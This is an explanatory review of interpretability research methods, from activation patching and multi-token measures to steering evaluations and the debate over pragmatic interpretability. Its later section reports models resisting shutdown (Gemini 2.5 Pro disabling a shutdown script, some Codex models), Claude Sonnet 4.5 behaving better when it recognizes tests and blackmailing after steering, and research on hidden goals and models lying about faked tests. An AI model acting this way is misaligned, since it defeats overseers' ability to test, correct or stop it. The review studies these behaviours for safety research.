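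They found similar gaps in somewhat larger models trained on Java functions. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on such names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in another language. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

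Circuits and rules such as "output the name that occurs once" are also simplifications of a model. The IOI circuit matched the model well on the original prompts but did not reproduce the model's drop in performance on sentences that repeat both names. Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the gaps they found may differ in size for whole circuits.

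Friedman and colleagues also draw a comparison with vision science that counts against Rust and Movshon. Friedman and colleagues point to cells in the retina that respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and say that no experiment with simple bars or grids could have revealed what these cells do.

### Matching next-token prediction to a simpler task

All these studies start with a component and examine what it does in ordinary text. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead look for parts of ordinary prediction that resemble a task simple enough to study. If GPT-2 predicted some kinds of token the same way it solves a minimal task, an explanation of how it solves the task would also explain how it predicts those tokens.

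Their method doesn't require knowing what the shared procedure is. They make variants of a model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it solves the task. Then they check whether the model's activations are more similar to its variant's or to a second model's, and repeat this for the second model. The score is 0 if each model is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if the variant is closer only half the time, meaning the two models can't be told apart.

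Sun and Toneva first tried this on a problem with known solutions, deciding whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built models that solve it by sorting and others that solve it by counting. The average score between different sorting methods was 0.43, while the score between sorting and counting was 0.01.

Sun and Toneva used GPT-2 and 100 sentences from a collection of web pages for ordinary text. The simpler task was to name a word's part of speech after a few examples, such as "adjective" for "fluffy". Next-token prediction as a whole had a score of 0.48 with this task. Articles and prepositions were no closer to it than the average token. Full stops and other sentence-ending marks were noticeably closer, as were closing brackets and quotation marks. Sun and Toneva had expected this because these marks depend more on grammar than on meaning. Opening brackets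 and punctuation in general were only slightly closer than average.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own. Predicting every kind of token scored as more similar to naming parts of speech than the sorting methods did to one another, even though those methods all sort a list and check the result. The difference between kinds of token is more informative, but it is also based on similarity between activations, which may arise without a shared mechanism. A more direct test would ablate the circuit for parts of speech and check whether GPT-2 gets worse at predicting full stops while predicting articles and prepositions as well as before.

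## Can the comparison stay controlled when the model writes freely?

The comparison can stay only partly controlled, because each method for studying longer answers removes some confounds and introduces others. A researcher can fix the text of an answer in advance, but this leaves out every other way of giving the same answer. If the researcher lets the model write instead, differences due to style and chance return.

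Such methods are still uncommon. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) notes that almost all of the literature deals with tasks that need only one token of output, and proposes next-token patching and joint-token patching as measures for longer answers.

### Adding up the change over several tokens

Both measures use the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after an intervention:

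KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

P is the original model, Q is the model after the intervention, and the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The result is 0 if the predictions haven't changed.

Next-token patching requires a reference answer, t*₁ to t*ₙ. Both versions of the model read the prompt and the first part of that answer, and the researcher compares what they predict next. The measure adds up the divergence at every step:

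next-token = KL(P(t₁) ‖ Q(t₁)) + Σᵢ KL(P(tᵢ | t*₁…t*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ Q(tᵢ | t*₁…t*ᵢ₋₁)), with i from 2 to n

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole answers, whatever their wording. For two tokens, the probability of an answer is P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁), so the logarithm of the ratio between P and Q splits into one part for each token. Averaging over the answers the original model would give leads to

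joint-token = KL(P(t₁) ‖ Q(t₁)) + Σ P(t₁) × KL(P(t₂ | t₁) ‖ Q(t₂ | t₁))

where the sum runs over every possible first token. The first term is the same in both measures. They differ in the second, because next-token patching looks only at what follows the reference token, while joint-token patching looks at what follows each token the model might have written.

For example, suppose a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower is and replies "Paris." with probability 0.6 and "In Paris" with probability 0.4. Each reply has two tokens, and the reference answer is "Paris.". One ablation damages the model's recall of the fact only in the second wording, so that after "In" it writes "London" 40 per cent of the time. Another leaves recall intact but makes the model begin with "In" 80 per cent of the time.

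| Ablation | Wrong replies | Next-token | Joint-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages the fact after "In" | 16% | 0 | 0.4 × ln(1/0.6) = 0.20 |
| Changes only the opening word | 0% | 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.38 | 0.38 |

Next-token patching doesn't detect the first ablation at all, because the reference answer doesn't contain "In". Joint-token patching detects it, but scores the harmless ablation almost twice as high. Both measures are therefore confounded by style, and next-token patching also doesn't account for competing wordings. Neither measure shows whether the model got better or worse, because correcting a mistake would also change the predictions. Sun notes that researchers could replace the KL divergence with another measure, as long as it captures the loss of performance.

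The joint-token measure takes far more computation than the next-token measure. The next-token measure can be computed exactly by running each version of the model once over the prompt and the reference answer. The joint-token measure needs a separate prediction for each possible beginning of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token answer has 50,000 possible beginnings and a three-token answer has 2.5 billion. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate the average from a sample of answers, which adds sampling noise.

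Sun used next-token patching on addition in Gemma 2 2B. Addition is a favourable case because a sum has one right answer and leaves little room for style. Sun sorted the problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight, and found a circuit for each type. The circuits formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number mostly belonged to a different group from problems with a longer second number, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Scoring only the first digit of the answer would have missed any component that matters only for later digits.

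### When there is no reference answer

If the task is to explain something or to reason aloud, there may be no second prompt with a different right answer to patch from. Sun's solution is clean-to-clean patching, which compares the model's response with a blank:

1. Let the model respond to the prompt, and keep the response.
2. Run the model on the prompt followed by padding tokens, which are fillers without content, so that the text is as long as the prompt and response together. Save the activations.
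3. Run the model on the prompt and its real response, patch in activations from the blank version, and see how much this disturbs the model's predictions of the response.

The components that matter are the ones the model needs to reproduce this exact response, compared with having written nothing. This comparison is very broad because a blank, unlike a matched prompt, shares no grammar, tone or topic with the response that would cancel out, so components that only handle grammar or format will appear alongside those that find the answer. The response is also only one of many the model could have given. And long runs of padding rarely if ever appear where the model would normally receive text, so the method may put the model into states that ordinary text never causes, a problem Zhang and Nanda suspected with random noise.

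Sun applied the method to a task in which Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judge whether statements about sport are plausible. For example, "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla plays soccer. Sun randomly split the questions into five parts and found a circuit for each. The five circuits were more alike when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than when it only gave examples with answers. Sun takes this as preliminary evidence that step-by-step reasoning makes a model reuse the same components. But the method can't rule out that reasoned answers repeat the same stock phrases across questions, and that the components that produce those phrases make the circuits look alike.

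### Scoring a complete answer

If there are two reference answers, a researcher can extend the logit difference to answers of any length through teacher forcing. The model reads a given answer instead of writing its own, and the researcher records the probability it assigned to each token along the way. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, did this with models that read numbers off bar charts. The score of an answer a with the tokens a₁ to a_T is

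S(a) = Σ ln P(aₜ | chart, question, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

They compared the right answer for the original chart, aₒ, with the right answer for an altered chart, a꜀, using the margin M = S(aₒ) − S(a꜀). They then ran the model on the altered chart, patched in activations from the original, and calculated what fraction of the margin this recovered, as is usually done with the logit difference.

If the bar stands at 25 in one chart and at 20 in the other, both answers begin with the token "2", because Qwen 2.5 splits numbers into digits. A score based on the first token would therefore be the same for both. When the score covers the whole answer, the shared "2" cancels and the margin depends on whether "5" or "0" comes next.

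Niu and colleagues used the measure to find out which part of the image carries information about a bar's height. They changed the height by one step on the axis and patched either the area around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, or the body of the bar, which is the same in both. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the top restored 78 per cent of the margin on average, compared with 33 per cent for the body. In InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 94 and 49 per cent. Little besides the height could explain this difference, since both conditions used the same charts, questions and answers.

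Teacher forcing keeps later text from diverging, because the model receives the same words before and after the patch. It also needs no samples or judge. But competition between wordings becomes a problem again, because the score compares only the two reference answers. A patch that made the model write "twenty-five" or "The bar reaches 25" would change the probability of "25", and the score would not count the new phrasing as correct. Niu and colleagues largely avoid this by asking for only an integer. They also use only pairs of charts that both models read correctly, so their results don't cover mistakes.

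When a question allows freer answers, one could add up the probabilities of several correct phrasings, as Hanna and colleagues did with valid years. The sum would miss some correct answers, because nobody can list every correct sentence, whereas there are at most a hundred two-digit years.

### Letting the model write after a patch

The alternative is to intervene once, let the model continue, and examine what it writes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with 1,319 mathematical word problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of them when prompted for step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and 8.7 per cent when prompted for only the number. The researchers copied the residual stream at a single token of the written reasoning into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer. The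 model then wrote up to 400 tokens, and a program checked whether the last number in the output was right.

At least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5 per cent of the problems, including most of those the model had got wrong when reasoning aloud. Luck could produce a similar figure, because a solution of 200 tokens allows more than 3,000 patches. If each had an independent one-in-500 chance of succeeding by luck, over 99 per cent of problems would have at least one success. The average success rate of a patch is more informative. It ranged from 18 to 33 per cent depending on the layer, compared with 8.7 per cent without a patch.

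To test whether any disturbance would produce the right answer, they took patches that had worked and replaced the copied vector with a random one of the same length. Only 20.7 per cent still worked, so the vector's content matters in most of the successful cases, but not in about a fifth of them.

Mehrafarin and colleagues also sorted the outputs into seven types. These are the results for Llama, in per cent:

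| What the model wrote | Share of outputs, patch from the first quarter of the reasoning | Share of outputs, patch from the last quarter | Correct, all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 21.9 | 9.8 | 62.5 |
| Equations only | 19.5 | 15.3 | 51.8 |
| Shortened reasoning | 8.6 | 5.9 | 36.6 |
| Final answer only | 32.9 | 48.6 | 10.8 |
| Words without an answer | 7.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Noise, such as repeated symbols | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
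| Nothing | 6.3 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

The classification is useful because it shows when the answer's format changes, and format is closely connected to correctness here. After the patches that work best, the model ignores the request for a bare number and reasons aloud. Reasoning aloud had already raised its accuracy from 8.7 to 84.6 per cent. A patch might therefore succeed because it carries part of the solution, or only because it makes the model start reasoning.

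One result favours the second explanation, at least for the early tokens. When the model had plenty of room to write, a single position and layer near the start of the reasoning was enough to solve 80 per cent of the problems, close to what the model achieves when simply asked to reason. Mehrafarin and colleagues interpret the early vectors as rich in information about the task, and they may be right, since the vectors come from the same problem. Patching in vectors from the reasoning on a different problem would help distinguish the two explanations.

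The length limit also affects the results. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter of the reasoning solved the most problems, although only after a search over at least 50 positions and layers. When it could write more, patches from the first quarter did better. Testing only short outputs would therefore have led to a different conclusion about where the useful information lies. The researchers also acknowledge that the boundaries between the types are not clear-cut. An equation with a few words around it could count as shortened reasoning or as equations only.

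### Noise from one token to the next

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir ran the missing comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), though in a much smaller model and on single attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 word problems, with and without reasoning. For each token of the reasoning, they copied one head's output at that token into the run without reasoning, right after the words "The answer is".

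Results for individual tokens were very noisy. A patch's effect depended heavily on which word it came from, and no single head moved the model noticeably towards the answers it gave after reasoning. The researchers therefore averaged the effects over parts of speech, such as verbs or numbers, chose the three best heads for each, and patched all the chosen heads together. This shifted the output. Activations from the reasoning on a different problem shifted it less, and random activations did not shift it. So these heads seem to carry some information specific to the problem, along with a more general push towards the kind of answer that follows reasoning.

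Averaging reduces the noise, but Dura and colleagues note that other groupings could rank the heads differently. The method is also slow. Scanning one token took about 30 seconds, so a 100-token solution takes roughly 50 minutes. Although the reasoning spans many tokens, they measured the effect only at the first token of the answer, so the measurement still can't distinguish numbers that begin with the same token.

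Their ablations let the model write freely. Removing the selected heads cut the number of problems solved with reasoning from 21 of 32 to none, while removing randomly chosen heads cut it to 12. But some of the failures were formatting errors, such as leaving out "The answer is" or mixing in material from the worked example in the prompt. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish a head that helps with arithmetic from one that keeps the answer in the expected place.

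### Drawing many continuations

A single continuation is partly a matter of luck, so one can draw a large number and compare the distributions of final answers. *Thought Anchors* does this to find out which sentences in a model's reasoning matter. The model was a version of Qwen-14B trained to reason, and the problems were ten mathematical questions that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each sentence, the method works as follows:

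1. Cut the reasoning off just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Cut it off just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets. The KL divergence between them is the importance of the sentence.

The third step filters out rewordings. If the model replaces "Let me convert this to decimal" with "I'll convert it to decimal", the continuation is weak evidence of what would happen without the idea. A program measures how similar the two sentences are and discards the continuation if they are too similar.

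An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, which turns free reasoning back into something like a single-item task. Under this method, sentences that carry out calculations appear most important, whereas under resampling the most important sentences are those that make a plan or express doubt.

For example, in one problem the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first bit is a zero that doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and from that point most continuations reach the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer directly after that sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's effect, because the model hasn't yet written out the conversion that leads to the right answer.

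Resampling handles several confounds well. The final answers are short and easy to compare, the wording of the reasoning is unconstrained, and every continuation is text that the model would produce. But resampling also reintroduces sampling noise. With 100 continuations in each set and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The error is larger after the third step removes some of the continuations. An average solution has 144 sentences, so analysing all of them would take nearly 29,000 continuations if each sentence needed its own two sets, or about half as many if neighbouring sentences shared sets.

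Deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is also a judgement, even if a program makes it. The cut-off is the median similarity across the study's sentence pairs, which is convenient, but there is no particular reason it should separate a new idea from a reworded one.

A sentence can also look unimportant because the model would have made the same point a little later. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient sentences are. The resampling in both studies intervenes on the text rather than the network, so it doesn't identify components. One could apply the same procedure before and after ablating a head, but this would require drawing all the continuations twice.

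### Switching the language of a program

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, tested more directly whether an analysis developed on short answers works in longer text. They had noticed that some attention heads produce words that describe the task. If one converts the output of such a head into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens for "The capital city of Japan is" include "city" and "cities", whereas other heads produce "Tokyo". They call a head a lexical task head if, for at least 10 per cent of the prompts, one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a list of words that describe the task.

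On 17 tasks with short answers, Llama 3.1 8B used largely the same lexical task heads whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it, with an average overlap of 73 per cent. The researchers also took the heads' average activations from ordinary prompts and inserted them into prompts that named no task, such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the model's performance, depending on the task.

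They then turned to 164 programming problems. They looked for heads whose output contained words like "Python" or "JavaScript", and amplified the Python heads while the model was completing a JavaScript function. With a small scaling factor, the model kept writing JavaScript; with a moderate one, it switched to Python 90 per cent of the time; and with a large one, it only repeated the word "Python". In the published example, the factors for these three outcomes were 1, 6 and 10.

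The method for finding heads carried over, which is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues searched for new heads for the two programming languages instead of reusing those from the tasks about capitals or antonyms. The result therefore doesn't show that a head found on a single-item task has the same function in long text.

The sample outputs also make it unclear what changed. At a factor of 6, the model wrote the comment "Your code here", then the comment "Python", and then a Python loop with every line commented out. As JavaScript, the function would do nothing. A count of languages includes this as a switch, but a programmer would see a JavaScript file with some Python in its comments. The reverse example, from Python to JavaScript, looks similar.

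The heads may also have only made the model write the word "Python", and the code then followed from that word. This is the confound of diverging text. A simple control would add the comment "Python" to the prompt without amplifying any heads. If the model switched languages just as often, the heads' direct contribution might be limited to that one word.

### Steering on forced choices and in free text

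Researchers who steer models have compared the two kinds of output more often than researchers who look for circuits have. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest or more willing to accept correction. In a common method, contrastive activation addition, the vector is the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show the behaviour and on answers that show the opposite. The vector affects a whole layer, so steering results don't carry over directly to single heads, but the measurement problem is the same.

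The usual test is a question with two options. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, give an example in which this test is misleading. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to itself and asked whether it authorized a change to a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" over "No, I don't authorize this change", but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

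This is only one pair of replies. A broader test used 50 open questions for each of several behaviours. GPT-4 wrote the answers, some showing the wanted behaviour and some the opposite. The test measured how steering changed the likelihood of each answer, mainly for answers where the unsteered model's preference was weakest or wrong. The figures below cover the hardest quarter of the answers, in normalized log likelihoods.

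| Steering towards | Wanted answers | Unwanted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (by a different method, inference-time intervention) | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Accepting correction | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Short-sighted choices | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Flattery | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Steering towards short-sighted choices made both the wanted and the unwanted answers less likely. The probability of the unwanted answers fell more, so the gap between the two moved in the intended direction, and the steering would have looked successful if only the gap had been measured.

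Pres and colleagues set out to test open-ended writing, but this measurement is closer to teacher forcing because GPT-4, not Llama, wrote the answers. They acknowledge that Llama might have worded them differently, so competing wordings are a problem here too. The table is evidence that steering has weaker effects outside multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't measure how often a steered model shows the behaviour in its own words.

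Reading the model's own words also has a drawback, because a single sample can hide the effect of steering. In their example, the model chose between a new car now and a better one in a year. After being steered towards short-sightedness, it chose to wait, which made the steering look like a failure. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39 at the decisive word, so another draw could easily have gone the other way. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

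Later studies are more favourable to steering, though they answer somewhat different questions. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) removed the options from multiple-choice questions to make them open-ended, and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. The method that had worked best on multiple choice, a simple difference of averages, was also best on most of the open-ended datasets and second best on the rest. But the study computed new vectors from open-ended questions and their answers, so although it shows that the ranking of methods largely carries over, it doesn't show how much of a given vector's effect would.

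*Where to Steer* (2026) chooses the steering layer separately for each input. This outperformed using a fixed layer, including on open-ended answers about truthfulness and safety. Strong steering can make text repetitive or incoherent, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 rate fluency, repetition and coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings were above 4.5 both with and without steering and did not differ substantially. Both studies depend on a judge model, so a change in style that affected the judge's ratings could be mistaken for a change in behaviour.

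In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, using two-option questions to choose the layer and strength, then froze these settings before testing. On new two-option questions, the effects closely matched the first measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Raj also tested the settings in free text for flattery, refusal and hallucination, where they carried over unevenly. Some settings also damaged abilities outside the three multiple-choice benchmarks that Raj had used to limit side effects. Forced-choice results can therefore replicate closely on new questions of the same kind and still be a poor guide to what the model will write.

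## Should researchers start from realistic problems instead?

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team thinks more researchers should start from realistic problems. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now chooses a practical problem, measures progress on a concrete task, and tries the simplest methods first, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, co-wrote both guides to activation patching discussed earlier, so the criticism comes from someone who helped develop the older methods.

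Starting from realistic problems answers Casper's complaint that researchers rarely argue that their tasks matter. Wang and colleagues started with a behaviour that was easy to measure and hoped to learn something general from it. Researchers on a pragmatic project start with a problem somebody needs to solve, then look for something relevant to measure.

### From a goal to a proxy task

The Google DeepMind team wants to help make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, go well. This aim is too vague to guide an experiment, so each project needs an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. Because this goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, the researchers also choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy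 task would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, and the rate had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The North Star here is to stop models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy task is to suppress this effect in Sonnet 4.5.

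The post describes several other pairs of goals and tasks:

| Goal | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a secret goal into a model, and have researchers who don't know it try to find it |
| Detect deception in future systems | Catch today's models lying in natural situations, for example about having faked tests |
| Control what a model learns from data with a misleading cue that can't be removed | Train on data where every example has the cue, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |
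| Understand what a model learns when it is trained to reason | Recover the trained model's performance from the untrained one with as little help as possible |

For the last of these, researchers let the untrained model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should stop and reconsider, which models often do by writing "Wait". This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that the training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

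A proxy task can also be a single prediction. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model does fairly well by this standard, because it correctly predicted errors on long lists. The Google DeepMind team would still ask which larger goal the prediction serves.

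The advice to start with simple methods comes from experience. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which was confused because the model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they edited the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Neither step required examining the model's activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

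This was also a controlled comparison. The researchers changed an instruction, kept the situation the same, and counted how often the behaviour occurred. It differs from the work on indirect object identification (IOI) mainly in what they chose to study.

### Why the team changed course

The team's first reason is that models have become more interesting, since they now show evaluation awareness, deception and other behaviour that earlier models did not. The second is that ambitious reverse engineering has been disappointing. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning. Superposition remains unsolved. Self-repair, as with the backup name movers in IOI, makes ablation results hard to interpret. There is also no sign that models built to be interpretable will become efficient enough for the most advanced systems.

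The team learned the most from its work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team spent much of 2024 on these and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed the original activations. The error went down, but nobody could say how useful a smaller error was. Practical tests were more informative. The team had expected detectors built from a few such features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than a simple steering vector at suppressing evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. They were useful, however, for finding things nobody was looking for, such as an internal signal for whether a model recognizes a person or place.

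Much of this is an argument against trying to explain a whole network, which the IOI study never attempted. But the post also advises against using toy models and "tiny language models (e.g. GPT-2 Small)" for open-ended exploration, because a researcher may end up studying quirks that don't generalize. The team accepts that projects on such models can be great if they have a convincing goal and proxy task.

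How far this advice applies depends on the researcher's goals. The team wants results that pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years. They concede that a North Star is less relevant to someone who only wants to know how networks compute, though they would still want an objective check on any insight.

### A proxy task is also a simplification

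A proxy task, like a minimal one, is a simplified version of something larger. Sonnet 4.5 in a staged test differs from the future model that the researchers care about, just as a sentence about Mary and John differs from ordinary prose. Researchers choose a minimal task because it lets them trace a cause. They choose a proxy task for its relevance to a problem, which doesn't make causes any easier to trace.

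The rise from 0 to 8 per cent is hard to interpret. The steering vector was meant to remove the model's awareness of being tested, but if it also encouraged bad behaviour, the model might have misbehaved only because of the intervention. The Google DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but calls it an important confounder to check for. The team also reports that several steering vectors completely stopped the model from saying it was in a test, but only some of them led it to blackmail anyone. So it is unclear what a successful vector changes. In an IOI experiment, the researcher can write a second prompt that differs in one name, but it is much harder to write a realistic test that differs from real use only in whether the model believes it is real.

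The successful vector came from one pair of contrasting prompts. So the simplest method that worked on this realistic problem used much the same idea as a minimal pair, although such prompts may well differ in more than one way.

Researchers can also get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The search for a secretly trained goal had a similar weakness, because the researchers received data that included some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search, which might find nothing in a real case.

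In the comments on the post, one reader argued that artificial cases are often better proxies than real ones. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the start of its answer, such as "My secret plan is". This works on current models, but a more capable model might notice the trick. Researchers could test whether the method will last by training a model to expect it, which makes the experiment less natural but more like the future situation. One of the post's authors agreed that such a model is useful for testing one specific effect, but doubted that exploring it freely would lead to useful discoveries, and preferred a real case like Sonnet 4.5 where one exists.

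Here too, as in psychology, a realistic look matters less than what the test and its target have in common.

### Larger models, natural data and many contexts

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field should judge its work by whether it leads to decisions people would not otherwise have made. They rate a study by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it has tested that action. Their checklist for researchers is to define a goal, identify an audience, propose an action, test it, and evaluate it in realistic settings, which means large models and non-synthetic datasets. The result should also beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, still hold when the setting varies, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

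The IOI study is unrealistic in both its model, GPT-2 small, and its inputs, which were template sentences. Orgad and colleagues complain more generally that many mechanistic studies examine how a model predicts a single token, although people use models to write longer texts. They consider such setups valuable as controlled testbeds, but think the results may not transfer. But they also credit Wang and colleagues with laying the groundwork for circuit analysis, and call this sort of exploratory work imperative for the field.

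Taken literally, the demand for non-synthetic data would exclude most activation patching, because researchers nearly always have to write at least one prompt of each pair. The checklist also requires proof that an intervention has a targeted effect, which usually takes matched comparisons. It makes more sense as a list of goals for a finished line of research than as a rule for every experiment.

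Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers must tie findings about a model's internals to its behaviour across many contexts. The copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small supports their argument, since its purpose became clear only when researchers studied it on ordinary text. But McDougall and colleagues had picked out that head because of the IOI study. The need for many contexts is therefore a better reason to continue after a minimal task than to avoid starting with one.

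Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likewise wants analyses of problems that matter, but thinks sceptics underrate what the field has already contributed. Potts's examples include the discovery of induction heads, which led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Olsson and colleagues had defined those heads on random tokens, a very unrealistic kind of text.

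### Can a metric crowd out understanding?

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post from 2026, argues that the pragmatic approach judges research both by whether it teaches researchers something about how a model works and by whether it improves a chosen number. Methods that look inside a model have to compete with simple prompting, which takes less effort. According to Yogesh, this competition soon makes the number the only criterion that counts, and researchers drop work that teaches them something but performs worse than a simple alternative.

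This worry about incentives is plausible, though the post gives little evidence that it has happened. The history of sparse autoencoders points somewhat the other way. The Google DeepMind team was pursuing understanding, yet it spent months reducing reconstruction error without a clear idea of what that number meant. Research aimed at understanding also needs measures, and they can be just as misleading.

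In the discussion under the December 2025 post, the researcher Richard Ngo argued more broadly that thinking about impact and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Ngo suggested that something similar had happened in AI, where researchers once tried to understand cognition but, with the rise of deep learning, put that aside to pursue "more legible metrics". Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to events afterwards.

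Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Ngo distinguished engineering, which tries to make models safer with whatever works, from science, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and asked for more science. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether partial fixes reliably help. The answer affects how the field should divide its effort, but it doesn't determine whether a given experiment should use a minimal task.

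The Google DeepMind team partly accepts the objection. They say that the most important insights may well come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should do it, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect researchers to explore too much because it is enjoyable. Their safeguard is to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task that could confirm the apparent findings.

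Their best example fits this advice only loosely. Lindsey's team began the work on Sonnet 4.5 by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful during the research. Trying to raise the measured rate of misbehaviour would have ruined this experiment, because the researchers wanted to know what that rate was. The team giving the advice attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

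### Findings that came before their uses

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, answered the pragmatic proposal with the history of the telescope (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In his account, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were already making spectacles in 1600, and a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass in 1608. Galileo improved the spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification and showed the Venetian senators ships that were still hours away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

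A reader named Davi objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long thought about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the story. In the new version, he defends research that starts from an important question, even if the answer has no foreseeable use. This is narrower than defending all curiosity, and it would not justify choosing a task only because it is easy. Bau also gives the pragmatists some credit, since Galileo's telescope depended on lenses that craftsmen had developed to help people read.

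Historical examples like these and Potts's show that basic findings can turn out to be useful, but not how often, because people remember Galileo and the induction heads and forget the studies that led nowhere. A fair comparison of the two strategies would follow all the projects of each kind from a given year, including the failures.

Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind the sparse Python models, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that AGI will probably look very different from current models, so methods that work for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. A researcher who knows why a method works has a better chance of seeing when it will fail. Gao compares relying on poorly understood methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem disappears, without knowing when it will return.

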